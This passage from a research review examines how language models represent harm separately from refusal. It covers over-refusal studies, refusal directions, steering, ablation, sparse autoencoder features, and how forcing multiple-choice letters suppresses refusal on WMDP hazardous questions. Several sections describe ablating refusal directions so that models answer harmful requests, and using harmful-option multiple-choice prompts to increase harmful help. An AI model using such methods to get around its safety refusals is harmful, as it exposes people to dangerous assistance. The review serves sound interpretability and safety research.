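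These findings are compatible because refused harmless prompts can have higher harm scores than answered harmless prompts and still score well below harmful ones. Suppose answered harmless prompts average 0, refused harmless prompts 0.3 and harmful prompts 1. The refused harmless prompts are closer to the harmless group, as Zhao and colleagues found, but still above it, as Weng and colleagues found. Weng and colleagues also report that the refused XSTest prompts had lower harm scores than harmful AdvBench prompts, which fits this explanation.

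Token position could also contribute. Weng and colleagues probed the last token before the answer, where the model may already be set to refuse. Their probes may have picked up some of that refusal, which would raise the harm scores of any refused prompt. Repeating their split at the last token of the instruction, before the template, would reduce this problem.

That earlier token also has a weakness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, which token ended the instruction explained the readings along the harm direction there. If harmful prompts tend to end without punctuation and harmless ones with a full stop or question mark, a refused harmless prompt could fall in the harmless group because of its punctuation.

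The harm readings reflected more than punctuation. After the researchers subtracted the average reading for each ending, readings from pairs of models trained on the same data still had an average correlation of 0.74, corrected for error, across 21 sets of training data. Zhao and colleagues' comparison would be more convincing with the same adjustment, or with prompts that all end in the same token.

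### How the choice of prompts changes the answer

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied harmless tasks that involve sensitive text, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the representations of refused harmless prompts lay among those of answered prompts for the same task, not among those of refused harmful prompts. The researchers took these representations from the final token, where Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite.

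The prompts may explain this difference. The translation prompts all share one template, and the sentiment prompts share another. At layer 12, prompts grouped clearly by task, with a silhouette score of 0.45 (a measure of how well clusters separate, with a maximum of 1). Grouping by whether the model refused was much weaker, peaking at 0.17 in a later layer. A refused translation request is therefore close to other translation requests, whether or not the model represents it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues used plain requests, which don't group this strongly by task.

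Maskey and colleagues also compared the direction for refusing harmful prompts with the direction for refusing harmless ones, and found a cosine of 0.41 at layer 17. They computed both directions by subtracting the same average, taken over harmless prompts that the model answered. Any difference between those prompts and both refused groups, such as a lack of sensitive words, would raise the cosine even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing else in common.

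A probe on the first layer distinguished the two kinds of refusal almost perfectly. Maskey and colleagues caution that the harmful and harmless texts came from different datasets, so the probe may have learned surface differences. That explanation is likely, because the first layer has done very little processing.

Kwon's results depend on both the comparison group and the probe's training data. The probe gave harmless XSTest prompts an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for XSTest's harmful prompts and 0.97 for AdvBench. With the original probe, only 12% of the harmless XSTest prompts scored above 0.5. When Kwon added a second source of harmful prompts to the training data, 64% did.

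On this evidence, over-refused prompts probably have somewhat raised harm readings, though usually lower than those of harmful prompts. It is less clear whether the rise causes the refusal. One test would be to lower the harm reading at the end of the instruction and check whether the refusals stop.

### Emotional openings

Emotional wording can make models refuse more harmless requests, even when it mentions nothing dangerous. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a first-person emotional statement to the start of each request and left the task unchanged. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.19% to 21.35% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.25% to 22.91% in Qwen3 8B. The validation set has only 128 harmless requests, so Llama's increase is about five requests and could be chance, but Qwen's is about 21 and is harder to dismiss.

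Emotional openings also moved harmless requests along a refusal direction in both models, but had no consistent effect on harmful ones. Miao and colleagues found the direction by training a probe to separate refusals from compliant replies, using both harmful and harmless requests. The direction may therefore encode harm as well as refusal, so the shift can't show whether the model represents emotional requests as more harmful.

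A second experiment is more useful here. If emotional openings cause refusals by moving requests along one axis, moving them back the same distance should undo the effect. Miao and colleagues tried this at the last input token and compared it with a random direction and with a combination of 32 components related to refusal. These are the refusal rates for harmless requests:

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
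|---|---|---|
| No emotional opening | 17.19% | 6.25% |
| Emotional opening | 21.35% | 22.91% |
| Moved back along the refusal direction | 21.35% | 18.75% |
| Moved along a random direction | 19.53% | 21.09% |
| Moved back using 32 components | 18.75% | 17.97% |

Reversing the shift along the refusal direction had no effect in Llama and removed only about a quarter of the increase in Qwen. Most of the effect of emotional wording therefore seems to lie outside that direction. But the researchers changed only one token at one layer, so information from other tokens could have restored the shift later. Even the 32 components removed less than a third of the increase in Qwen.

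In some of these replies, the model doesn't refuse in the usual sense but reassures the user and ignores the task. Miao and colleagues counted such replies as non-answers in a separate analysis of 128 emotional requests. Qwen left 18 of the requests (14%) unanswered, well below its refusal rate of 22.91%, so the two scoring methods count refusals differently. A model could also comfort the user and omit the answer without making any judgment about harm.

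### Harmful text in a harmless task

A request to make hateful text less offensive is harmless, even though the text itself is harmful. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) defines the toxicity of the content and the acceptability of the task as separate properties. Im, Yuan and Färber gave nine models thousands of toxic English texts to rewrite. Refusal rates, which include replies that completed the task but added moral commentary, ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% depending on the model and dataset.

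The refused texts were generally more toxic than their dataset's average, which suggests that the models respond to the harm in the text even when the task would reduce it. Such a refusal doesn't show that harm recognition and refusal are separate, because the model may be correctly recognising harmful content. Researchers would need to measure the harm in the quoted text separately from the harm in granting the request. A probe trained only on direct harmful requests could easily mix the two.

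Refusals also varied with the group a text targeted. Im and colleagues divided each target group's share of the refused texts by its share of all the texts, so a ratio of 1 means that the group's texts were refused at the average rate. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. They also argue that swear words matter less than overall toxicity, because only about 20% to 60% of refused texts contained any. That range is hard to interpret without the same figure for texts that the models agreed to rewrite.

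Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09% when the English texts were translated into Chinese, rewritten by the model and translated back. Toxicity scores and the frequency of swear words stayed close to those of the original texts, so translation doesn't seem to have reduced refusals by softening the texts. The models may recognise less harm in Chinese, or they may recognise it equally well but link it less strongly to refusal. Comparing harm readings for the same text in both languages could distinguish these explanations.

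Training data may also link harmless wording directly to refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* divides the example replies used in safety training into a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a similar level. This suggests that models learn to give stock refusals in response to superficial features of a prompt. However, training on explanations could also improve a model's judgment of harm, and we can't tell from a lower refusal rate alone whether that judgment changed or the link between wording and refusal did.

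## Different kinds of refusal and their directions

Chat models also decline requests that involve no harm. For example, a user may ask for a transcript of a recording they haven't attached, or about an event after the model's training ended. A model with a single axis for harm and refusal would have to represent these requests as harmful or decline them by some other mechanism.

Researchers who compare kinds of refusal mostly ask how many dimensions refusal has, but the answer doesn't settle whether models represent harm separately from refusal. Suppose a model has one axis for fraud and another for violence, each running from harm and refusal to harmlessness and compliance. Refusal then has two dimensions, but the model still can't recognise fraud or violence without moving towards refusal. Another model might have only one refusal dimension and a separate one for harm. A component shared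 by refusals of harmful and unanswerable requests would be more informative, because it is unlikely to represent harm.

### Eleven categories of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six cover requests that a model should decline for reasons of safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover other reasons:

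- incomplete requests
- questions too ambiguous to answer
- tasks the model can't do, such as transcribing audio
- "humanizing" questions that treat the model as a person, such as "Why did you hit me?"

The last category comes from XSTest. Its label is "over-refusal", but its direction compares XSTest's harmful prompts with its harmless ones.

For each category, the researchers averaged the model's activations over 32 prompts that it declined and subtracted the average over 32 harmless prompts that it answered. In Gemma, the cosines between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, with an average of 0.55. They ranged from −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, to 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. The average cosine was 0.71 among the safety categories and XSTest, 0.64 among the four non-safety categories, and 0.42 between the two groups.

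Random error hardly affects these figures. Directions from different samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99, so the split-half correction raises 0.42 only to 0.43. Some of the samples overlapped, which could inflate those cosines. Any two sets of 32 from the 47 hate speech prompts, for example, share at least 17. But even a split-half cosine of 0.9 would give a corrected value of only 0.47.

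### What a shared set of harmless prompts does

The correction can't remove an error that all the samples share. Ten of the 11 directions subtract harmless prompts from the same dataset, WildGuardMix. Let u and v be the averages for two categories of refusal and b the average for the harmless prompts, all measured from a common centre. If the three are perpendicular and have the same length L, then:

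(u − b)·(v − b) = b·b = L²

‖u − b‖ = ‖v − b‖ = √2 L

cosine = L² / 2L² = 0.5

Two categories with nothing in common would therefore get a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues report.

Their cosines suggest that the choice of datasets did have a large effect. The four non-safety directions all compare prompts from a dataset called CoCoNot with harmless ones from WildGuardMix. Averaging the cosines between these four and each safety-related direction gives:

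| Direction | Source of its two groups of prompts | Average cosine with non-safety directions |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | XSTest for both | 0.12 |
| General safety | WildGuardMix for both | 0.24 |
| Four SorryBench categories | SorryBench and WildGuardMix | 0.48 |
| CoCoNot safety | CoCoNot and WildGuardMix | 0.64 |

When both groups come from one dataset, differences in style between datasets mostly cancel. The similarity is low in those two rows and rises as the directions have more sources in common. Refusals for safety and refusals for other reasons may therefore be much less similar than the average of 0.42 suggests. But the source doesn't explain all of the similarity, because CoCoNot's safety direction is closer to the four SorryBench directions, at 0.85, than to the other CoCoNot directions.

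*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found a similar effect in a speech model. The cosines between directions for different emotions fell by roughly a third when the directions came from separate groups of speakers instead of the same speakers. An equivalent check for refusal would give each category its own harmless prompts, matched in source and style.

Joad and colleagues also built a direction from harmless prompts that Gemma had refused. In a large pool of prompts, its cosine with the direction for refused harmful prompts was only 0.10. The directions' split-half cosines were 0.77 and 0.92, and correcting for noise in the two estimates raises the cosine between them to 0.12. They conclude that refusals of harmless prompts have a different direction from refusals of harmful ones.

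Their results for XSTest suggest the opposite. A direction computed from 23 refused harmless XSTest prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the pool's direction for refused harmful prompts, but 0.15 with its direction for refused harmless ones. The pool may contain many harmless requests that Gemma declined because it lacked some information or ability. XSTest's harmless prompts sound dangerous, and refusing them seems to resemble refusing harmful requests. This is consistent with the somewhat raised harm readings that Weng and colleagues found.

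### A common control or a blunt tool

To test what the directions do, Joad and colleagues steered each model on 200 prompts, 50 for each combination of whether the model should decline and whether it originally did. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should decline and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Most directions had similar effects in the other two models, but in Qwen the direction for incomplete requests left both rates near their original 50%. The researchers conclude that the directions act as one shared control.

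But once a model refuses nearly everything, differences between directions can't show. They were visible in Gemma at a more moderate strength:

| Direction | Should decline: refused | Harmless: refused | Harmless: refused under stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tasks the model can't do | 95% | 69% | 96% |
| Humanizing questions | 100% | 66% | 97% |
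| Incomplete requests | 94% | 47% | 88% |

Joad and colleagues acknowledge these differences but argue that the curves have the same shape. Comparing the directions fairly requires adjusting their strengths until they cause equal over-refusal. Six directions made Gemma refuse 65% to 71% of harmless prompts at one of the tested strengths, and 95% to 100% of the prompts it should decline. State-trace analysis would predict this if one hidden quantity controlled both rates. However, at every strength Gemma refused at least 89% of the prompts it should decline, so two different mechanisms could have produced almost the same curve.

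Different directions can also have similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports nearly perpendicular vectors with comparable effects on behaviour, though on a task other than refusal. Directions for harm and for missing information could both lead to refusal if each makes the model start its response with the same words.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. Kazei took factual questions that Qwen3 1.7B either answered wrongly or declined, and used different methods to find three directions for declining. The directions were 50° to 81° apart, but steering along any of them made most wrong answers begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff".

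Only about a third of the steered replies went on to decline, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing any activations, produced refusals at about the same rate. When Kazei steered the model on questions it had answered correctly, the strongest steering made all 30 replies begin like refusals, but 53% still contained the right answer. These directions seem to control how a reply opens, and ordinary text generation determines the rest.

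Random directions of the same length did not have this effect at moderate strengths, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. But a shared effect on the first word is much weaker evidence of a common mechanism than a shared effect on the decision to refuse. Joad and colleagues could tell these effects apart by recording how often each direction changes the opening words and how often the reply then withholds an answer.

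Refusal may occupy so few directions partly because the example refusals used in training often begin the same way, such as with "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the refusal direction in a small OLMo 2 model to training on the first token of example refusals. Training on refusals with more varied openings spread the changes to the model over more directions.

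### Different reasons for the same refusal

In Joad and colleagues' study, steering along different directions changed the reasons models gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the humanizing direction replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. Steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it didn't understand. On 25 prompts that it normally refused, Gemma cited its limits in all of its refusals under humanizing steering, and treated the request as unclear in 76% of its refusals under incomplete-request steering. Llama's reasons were less consistent.

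The researchers tested whether topic explained these differences by rewriting the prompts behind some directions to keep the same subject but invite another kind of refusal. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect, so the reason for refusing can be only partly separated from the prompts' content.

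Steering along these directions could produce refusals without a harm judgment, which a single axis would rule out. If steering along the incomplete-request direction makes a model decline a request for a cake recipe because it "doesn't understand", the model may not represent the request as harmful. But as with the refusals about yoga, researchers can't tell this from the stated reason, so they would have to measure harm separately.

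Ablation gives some evidence that the kinds of refusal overlap. Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma and tested the model on 47 prompts per category that it had originally refused. The refusal rate fell to 0–15% in the safety categories and XSTest, but only to 34–45% in the four non-safety categories. The safety direction therefore contributed to more than half of the non-safety refusals, while the rest occurred without it.

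The corresponding range in Llama and Qwen was 11% to 49%. Those figures are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the prompts by whether Gemma refused them and don't report how many the other two models refused before ablation. Some of the remaining refusals may also be clarifying questions. When asked where to take a friend for dinner, one model replied "Please tell me more about your friend", and the classifier that scored the replies counted this as a refusal. Human raters disagreed about such replies.

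Joad and colleagues also ablated directions that sampled equally from all 11 categories, which removed 27% to 46% of refusals on average, depending on the model and the number of prompts. This suggests some overlap between categories, but much less than the paper claims. It reports that a direction mixed from all 11 categories removed 70% to 87% of refusals, and takes this as evidence of a shared component. The detailed results attribute those higher figures to other directions, and the Qwen direction used prompts from a single dataset.

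### Shared and specific features

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to look for shared components. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z measures how active that feature is. Almost all the z values are 0 for any one activation, and none is negative. The network learns its features without labels, and many match recognisable topics or kinds of wording. The dictionary Joad and colleagues used for Gemma has 16,384 features at each layer.

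For each category, they scored every feature by the share of refused prompts on which it was active minus the share of answered harmless prompts on which it was active. A feature active on 90% of the refused prompts and 10% of the harmless ones scores 0.8. They then compared the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each category and found a large set shared across categories and smaller sets specific to one or a few.

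They put the core at 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer. Those numbers can't be right, because the core can't be larger than the overlap between any two lists, and their smallest pairwise overlaps are 787, 767 and 731 at the three layers. Even these are far above the 61 or so features that two random lists of 1,000 would share. But lists this long may include many features that barely differ between refused and answered prompts, and the shared harmless prompts could also raise the overlap.

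Steering used only the top 10 features for each category, and it again raised refusal and over-refusal together. Random sets of features had much weaker effects. The overlap among the top 10 would therefore be better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap among 1,000.

A language model named the features from the prompts that activated them most. Some specific features responded to requests for audio transcription or visual art. The names of shared features depended on the dataset. The model named one "missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data and "malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime. A feature active for both malware and a missing attachment could represent declining rather than harm. It could also respond to something simpler that the prompts share, such as a demand for a finished product.

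According to Joad and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yeo and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders and found separate sets of features for harm and refusal. Joad and colleagues also cite work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay dormant until an intervention suppresses earlier ones. These dormant features would make ablation results harder to interpret, since any refusals that remain may depend on features the model doesn't normally use.

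### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by their effects instead of subtracting averages. Their method adjusts a direction until adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

They extended the search to whole regions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of all the directions that mix a set of perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N without negative weights:

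r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

In two dimensions, such a cone is a quarter of a plane, including both edges. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone to check their effects. In cones with more dimensions, the weakest directions were less effective, especially in smaller models.

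A cone doesn't require several refusal decisions. Suppose that a model refuses when w·h passes a cut-off, where w is a single direction of length 1. If w is an equal mix of N perpendicular vectors, each has a cosine of 1/√N with w, so adding any of them pushes the model towards refusal. Ablating a direction v of length 1 from an activation h = sw leaves:

w·h′ = s(1 − (w·v)²)

Ablating w, the direction at the centre of the cone, reduces s to zero. Ablating one of the N edges leaves s(1 − 1/N), which is half of the original value in two dimensions and 80% in five. Ablating directions near the edges therefore becomes less effective as the cone gains dimensions, which resembles what Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

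Because perpendicular refusal directions can still affect each other in later layers, Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that meet their stricter test of representational independence. If x is the normal activation at a layer and x′ the activation when the model runs with direction μ ablated, the test requires at every layer that:

cos(x′, λ) = cos(x, λ)

The same must hold with λ and μ swapped. The search can satisfy this only approximately, by penalising changes in the cosines at the last token of harmful prompts.

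They found several such directions. Each affected refusal more than random vectors did, though later ones had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. They take this as evidence that several independent mechanisms produce refusal.

The single decision in the example above would give the same result if the N vectors were separate inputs to it. Ablating one input would leave the others unchanged, and ablating k of them would remove k/N of the total. So the experiments are good evidence for several independent contributions to refusal, but not for several decisions. Some of the contributions may be signs of harm, and measuring whether ablating each direction changed the model's judgment of harm would help identify those, but the researchers didn't do this.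 They also note that they trained every direction towards the same target replies, which may have limited the search to similar mechanisms.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, gave each kind of refusal its own controls instead of using a shared set of harmless prompts. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts, with each group sharing a topic and format. One prompt in each group asks about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, and another asks for something sensitive. The other two are controls, each changing one of these prompts as little as possible to make it one the model can properly answer. A group might ask for the phone numbers of four different targets.

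They tested three chat models and a version of each with extra training in both knowledge and safety refusals. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Each direction has its own controls, so these cosines are better evidence of a shared component than those across Joad and colleagues' categories. However, choosing the layer with the greatest similarity favours high values.

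Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part, halfway between the two, and a part specific to one kind of refusal. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1, and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add no new evidence, because they follow from the cosine c:

shared part = √((1 + c)/2)

specific part = √((1 − c)/2)

Even two perpendicular directions would have a shared part of length 0.71.

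When the researchers translated the shared direction into words, it favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The shared direction therefore looks like a general refusal component, and the difference looks like the reason for refusing, which would support separating refusal from harm. But the unanswerable prompts cover the same sensitive topics as the unsafe ones, including personal data and cybersecurity. The model may still treat a request for an invented person's phone number as a privacy violation, so the shared component could include harm.

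Itai and colleagues used more neutral questions for their knowledge direction, such as who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. They also built directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, again from matched pairs. Steering a small Qwen model along any one direction affected how often it declined the other two kinds of prompt, and the directions shared a component. This overlap is harder to explain by harm, since neither an invented novel nor an ambiguous film title is dangerous. The shared component may still represent only the wording of a refusal.

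Son and colleagues also report that probes trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but probes trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing gives 50%. They infer from this asymmetry that safety refusals depend more on the shared component.

A difference in cut-offs could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose that both kinds of refusal lie on a single scale at these positions:

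| | Control, answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0 | 4 |
| Safety | 2.5 | 4 |

A probe trained on the knowledge prompts would put its cut-off at 2 and classify every safety prompt as refused, so it would be right half the time. A probe trained on the safety prompts would put its cut-off at 3.25 and classify every knowledge prompt correctly. Safety controls could well score higher on such a scale, because they closely resemble sensitive requests. Comparing AUCs would remove this problem, since AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

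The signals specific to each kind of refusal separated sharply only in the final layers. Son and colleagues therefore describe refusal as "commit-then-specify": the model first commits to refusing and later represents the reason. That may describe how the model words its reply, but something about the request must trigger the commitment. They examined activations only at the last token of the prompt, so they could have missed harm recognition at the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found it.

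Wang and colleagues tried to isolate refusal by holding the question fixed. They paired each of 200 harmless questions with a refusal and with a helpful answer, then built directions from the difference in activations. Even five of these directions together did not reliably control refusal, which they take as a sign that general refusal has a richer structure than safety refusal. However, they took the activations from the end of the finished reply, and directions that identify a refusal the model has already written may be poor at starting or preventing one.

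### Estimating several directions at once

The search for concept cones takes hours of computation even on fairly small models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, estimates several directions in seconds. The method trains a predictor f to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. At each prompt it calculates the gradient ∇f, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, and then combines the gradients from all n prompts:

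M = (1/n) Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ

The main directions of M are those that most affect the predictor's output. With a linear probe, every gradient would point the same way, so M would contain only one direction. Winninger's predictor can have a curved boundary, so its gradients can differ between prompts.

Ablating one direction suppressed most refusals in Qwen3 1.7B and about half in the 4B model. The 8B model answered 20% of harmful requests with one direction ablated, 62% with three and 73% with five. The 14B model answered only 19% even with five ablated. Ablating random directions affected refusals only in the smallest model. Winninger concludes that one direction isn't enough in larger models. Size may not be the only reason, since Arditi and colleagues reported success with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Qwen3 models can also reason before they answer, and Yamaguchi and colleagues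 found ablation less reliable in reasoning models.

In steering experiments, by contrast, only the first direction clearly produced refusals of harmless requests in the 8B model. The second did so for some requests but soon made the output incoherent, and the other three had little or no effect. Winninger can't say whether this reflects an implementation error or the real structure of refusal.

Another explanation is that the extra directions represent harm. The predictor learned to predict whether prompts were harmful, not whether the model refused them, so its directions could be several signs of harm that feed a single refusal mechanism. Removing several signs might stop a refusal, while adding one minor sign to a harmless request might not trigger a refusal. The prompts were also in several languages, which could have added more directions.

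Maskey and colleagues estimated dimensions more simply, by counting the principal components needed to capture 80% of the variation among refused prompts. Refused harmless prompts required substantially more components than refused harmful ones. But this count reflects every difference among the prompts, including topic and task, so it can't show that over-refusal itself has more dimensions. Applying Winninger's method to harmful prompts alone, with labels for whether the model refused, would come closer to counting the dimensions of refusal.

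## How multiple-choice questions change refusal

In most of the experiments so far, the model could reply in its own words, but many benchmarks require it to choose A, B, C or D. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same hazardous questions with and without answer options. The models almost never refused when they had to reply with a letter. This would be good evidence that recognition and refusal are separate if the models still recognised the harm as fully as before, but a single axis could explain the result if recognition fell too.

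### A benchmark of knowledge, not refusal

The questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It tests what models know about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and whether researchers can remove that knowledge. Experts wrote the questions to cover dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, but left out the most sensitive information. Li and colleagues note that a high score does not make a model unsafe.

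It is therefore unclear whether a model should refuse these questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe the knowledge in the biology part as related to biological threats "yet harmless", so some refusals may be over-refusals. They also found that always choosing the longest option correctly answers 46% of the biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so a correct letter is only partial evidence that the model knows the answer.

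### Refusal rates in the two formats

Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with Qwen's reasoning switched off. For the open-ended version, they removed the answer options and reworded the 830 questions that depended on them. They sampled ten replies per open-ended question from Llama and eight from Qwen, then searched the replies for refusal phrases. For the multiple-choice version, they looked only at the most likely next token and counted it as a refusal if it wasn't one of the four answer letters.

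| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Open replies that refused | 3,713 of 36,680 (10.1%) | 375 of 29,344 (1.3%) |
| Multiple-choice refusals | Almost none | Almost none |

The models chose the correct letter about as often for questions they tended to refuse as for questions they never refused. A multiple-choice score therefore can't predict whether a model will refuse the same question when a user asks it without answer choices.

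Part of the gap could come from the scoring, because a question that Llama refuses in 30% of samples counts as answered when the score depends only on the most likely token. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points, with the direction varying by benchmark. Gringras attributes these gaps to the measurement procedure, since the two formats also used different scoring methods. But scoring can't explain the whole gap on WMDP, because the probability of a refusal's first word was also close to zero in multiple choice.

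At least one AI system refuses some multiple-choice exam questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on five of eight benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. One of the five was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The refusals could come from the model or from a separate filter.

### The instruction matters more than the options

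A multiple-choice prompt usually adds answer options and an instruction to reply with only a letter. Epifantsev and colleagues tested these separately on 154 questions that Llama refused in most open replies but answered correctly in multiple choice. With the options alone, the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I", as nearly all its refusals do, was about 0.5. Adding a sentence that identified the question as multiple choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. The instruction to give only a letter reduced it to about 0.05, whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.

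A refusal in words would break that instruction, so the model has no permitted way to decline. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) raises a similar objection to political surveys of models, arguing that the side a model picks when forced to choose is poor evidence of what it would do by default. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that when the prompt did not force an answer, several models more often refused the harmless task of judging whether text was offensive.

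Multiple-choice questions also increase harmful help in replies that go beyond a single letter. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on harmful requests rewritten as questions whose options were all harmful. Even without counting bare letters as harmful help, the study found that the models gave such help much more often than when asked open-ended questions. Adding an option to refuse sharply reduced harmful help in several of the more capable models, often to nearly zero.

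### How far the activations point towards refusal

Epifantsev and colleagues built a refusal direction from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts for safety research. At each layer, they used the difference in means between prompts the model refused and prompts it did not. They then took the cosine between this direction and the activation for each WMDP question. These are the results for Llama at layer 11:

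| Prompts | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Questions usually refused when open, asked openly | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions in multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless reference prompts | 0.03 |

Epifantsev and colleagues describe this as a threefold drop, but harmless prompts already have a cosine of 0.03. Measured from that baseline, the reading falls from about 0.085 to 0.0065, so only 8% of it remains. However, the references do not include harmless questions in multiple-choice form. The format might lower the reading for every question, in which case hazardous questions could still stand out from harmless ones.

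Comparing questions within each format avoids this problem. In the open-ended format, the questions Llama refused most often had the highest cosines, and those it never refused had the lowest. This ordering disappeared in multiple choice. In Qwen, the cosines were close to zero in both formats and only 67 refused questions were available, so Epifantsev and colleagues treat the Qwen results as only suggestive.

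They checked the direction by steering and ablation on standard sets of harmful and harmless prompts. Adding it made Llama refuse more, and ablating it made Llama refuse less. Ablation also lowered the probability of a refusal on open WMDP questions. In multiple choice, it left the probability of the correct letter almost unchanged, which they take to mean that the direction carries no information about the answer. But the multiple-choice activations had almost no component along that direction, so ablation removed very little. Adding the direction to multiple-choice prompts, at the strength found in open ones, would be a better test of whether the model fails to refuse because the refusal signal is missing.

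### Does choosing a letter block refusal?

Epifantsev and colleagues propose that the model chooses a letter so quickly that a slower process leading to refusal never starts. To track both processes, they read next-word probabilities at each layer, as Weng and colleagues did, but with a correction trained for each layer. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama, while the probability of "I" stayed near zero. On open questions, "I" gradually became more likely from about layer 11.

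The comparison between the two formats is weaker because each had its own trained correction. Multiple-choice prompts nearly always end in a letter, so a correction trained only on them learns to predict letters. It could show almost no refusal in the middle layers even if those layers held a refusal signal. Training one correction on both formats would reduce this bias.

Ablating the ten attention heads in Llama that added most to the four answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of "I" from under 0.01 to 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect.

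That rise does not require any return of a refusal signal, because next-word probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose that the four letters together start at 0.98, the correct one at 0.77 and "I" at 0.0075. If ablation makes every letter seven times less likely relative to all other words, the new probabilities are:

total before rescaling = 0.98/7 + 0.02 = 0.16

correct letter = (0.77/7) / 0.16 ≈ 0.69

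"I" = 0.0075 / 0.16 ≈ 0.05

This roughly reproduces both changes without making refusal more likely relative to other words. If ablation really released a refusal, "I" should also become more likely relative to words such as "The", which often begins Llama's ordinary answers.

Another difficulty is that the refusal reading is already low at layer 11, before the letter becomes likely at layers 15 to 18 and before the ablated heads in layers 24 to 31. Later layers can't affect earlier ones while the model processes the prompt, so neither the heads nor the letter's rise in probability can have caused that low reading. The heads may mainly strengthen a choice that the model has already made. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) traced the choice of letter to attention in a few middle layers and found that a small set of later heads then raises that letter's probability.

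Epifantsev and colleagues also acknowledge that ablation did not restore refusal in Qwen, or when the system prompt demanded a letter. The evidence that the instruction lowers refusal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that choosing a letter blocks it.

### Whether the model still recognises the harm

Epifantsev and colleagues describe their work as extending Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness and refusal, but they measured only a refusal direction, so their results can't show whether harm recognition stays the same. We can't assume that it does, because Chua and colleagues' results for different jailbreaks suggest that a prompt can lower either harmfulness or refusal readings.

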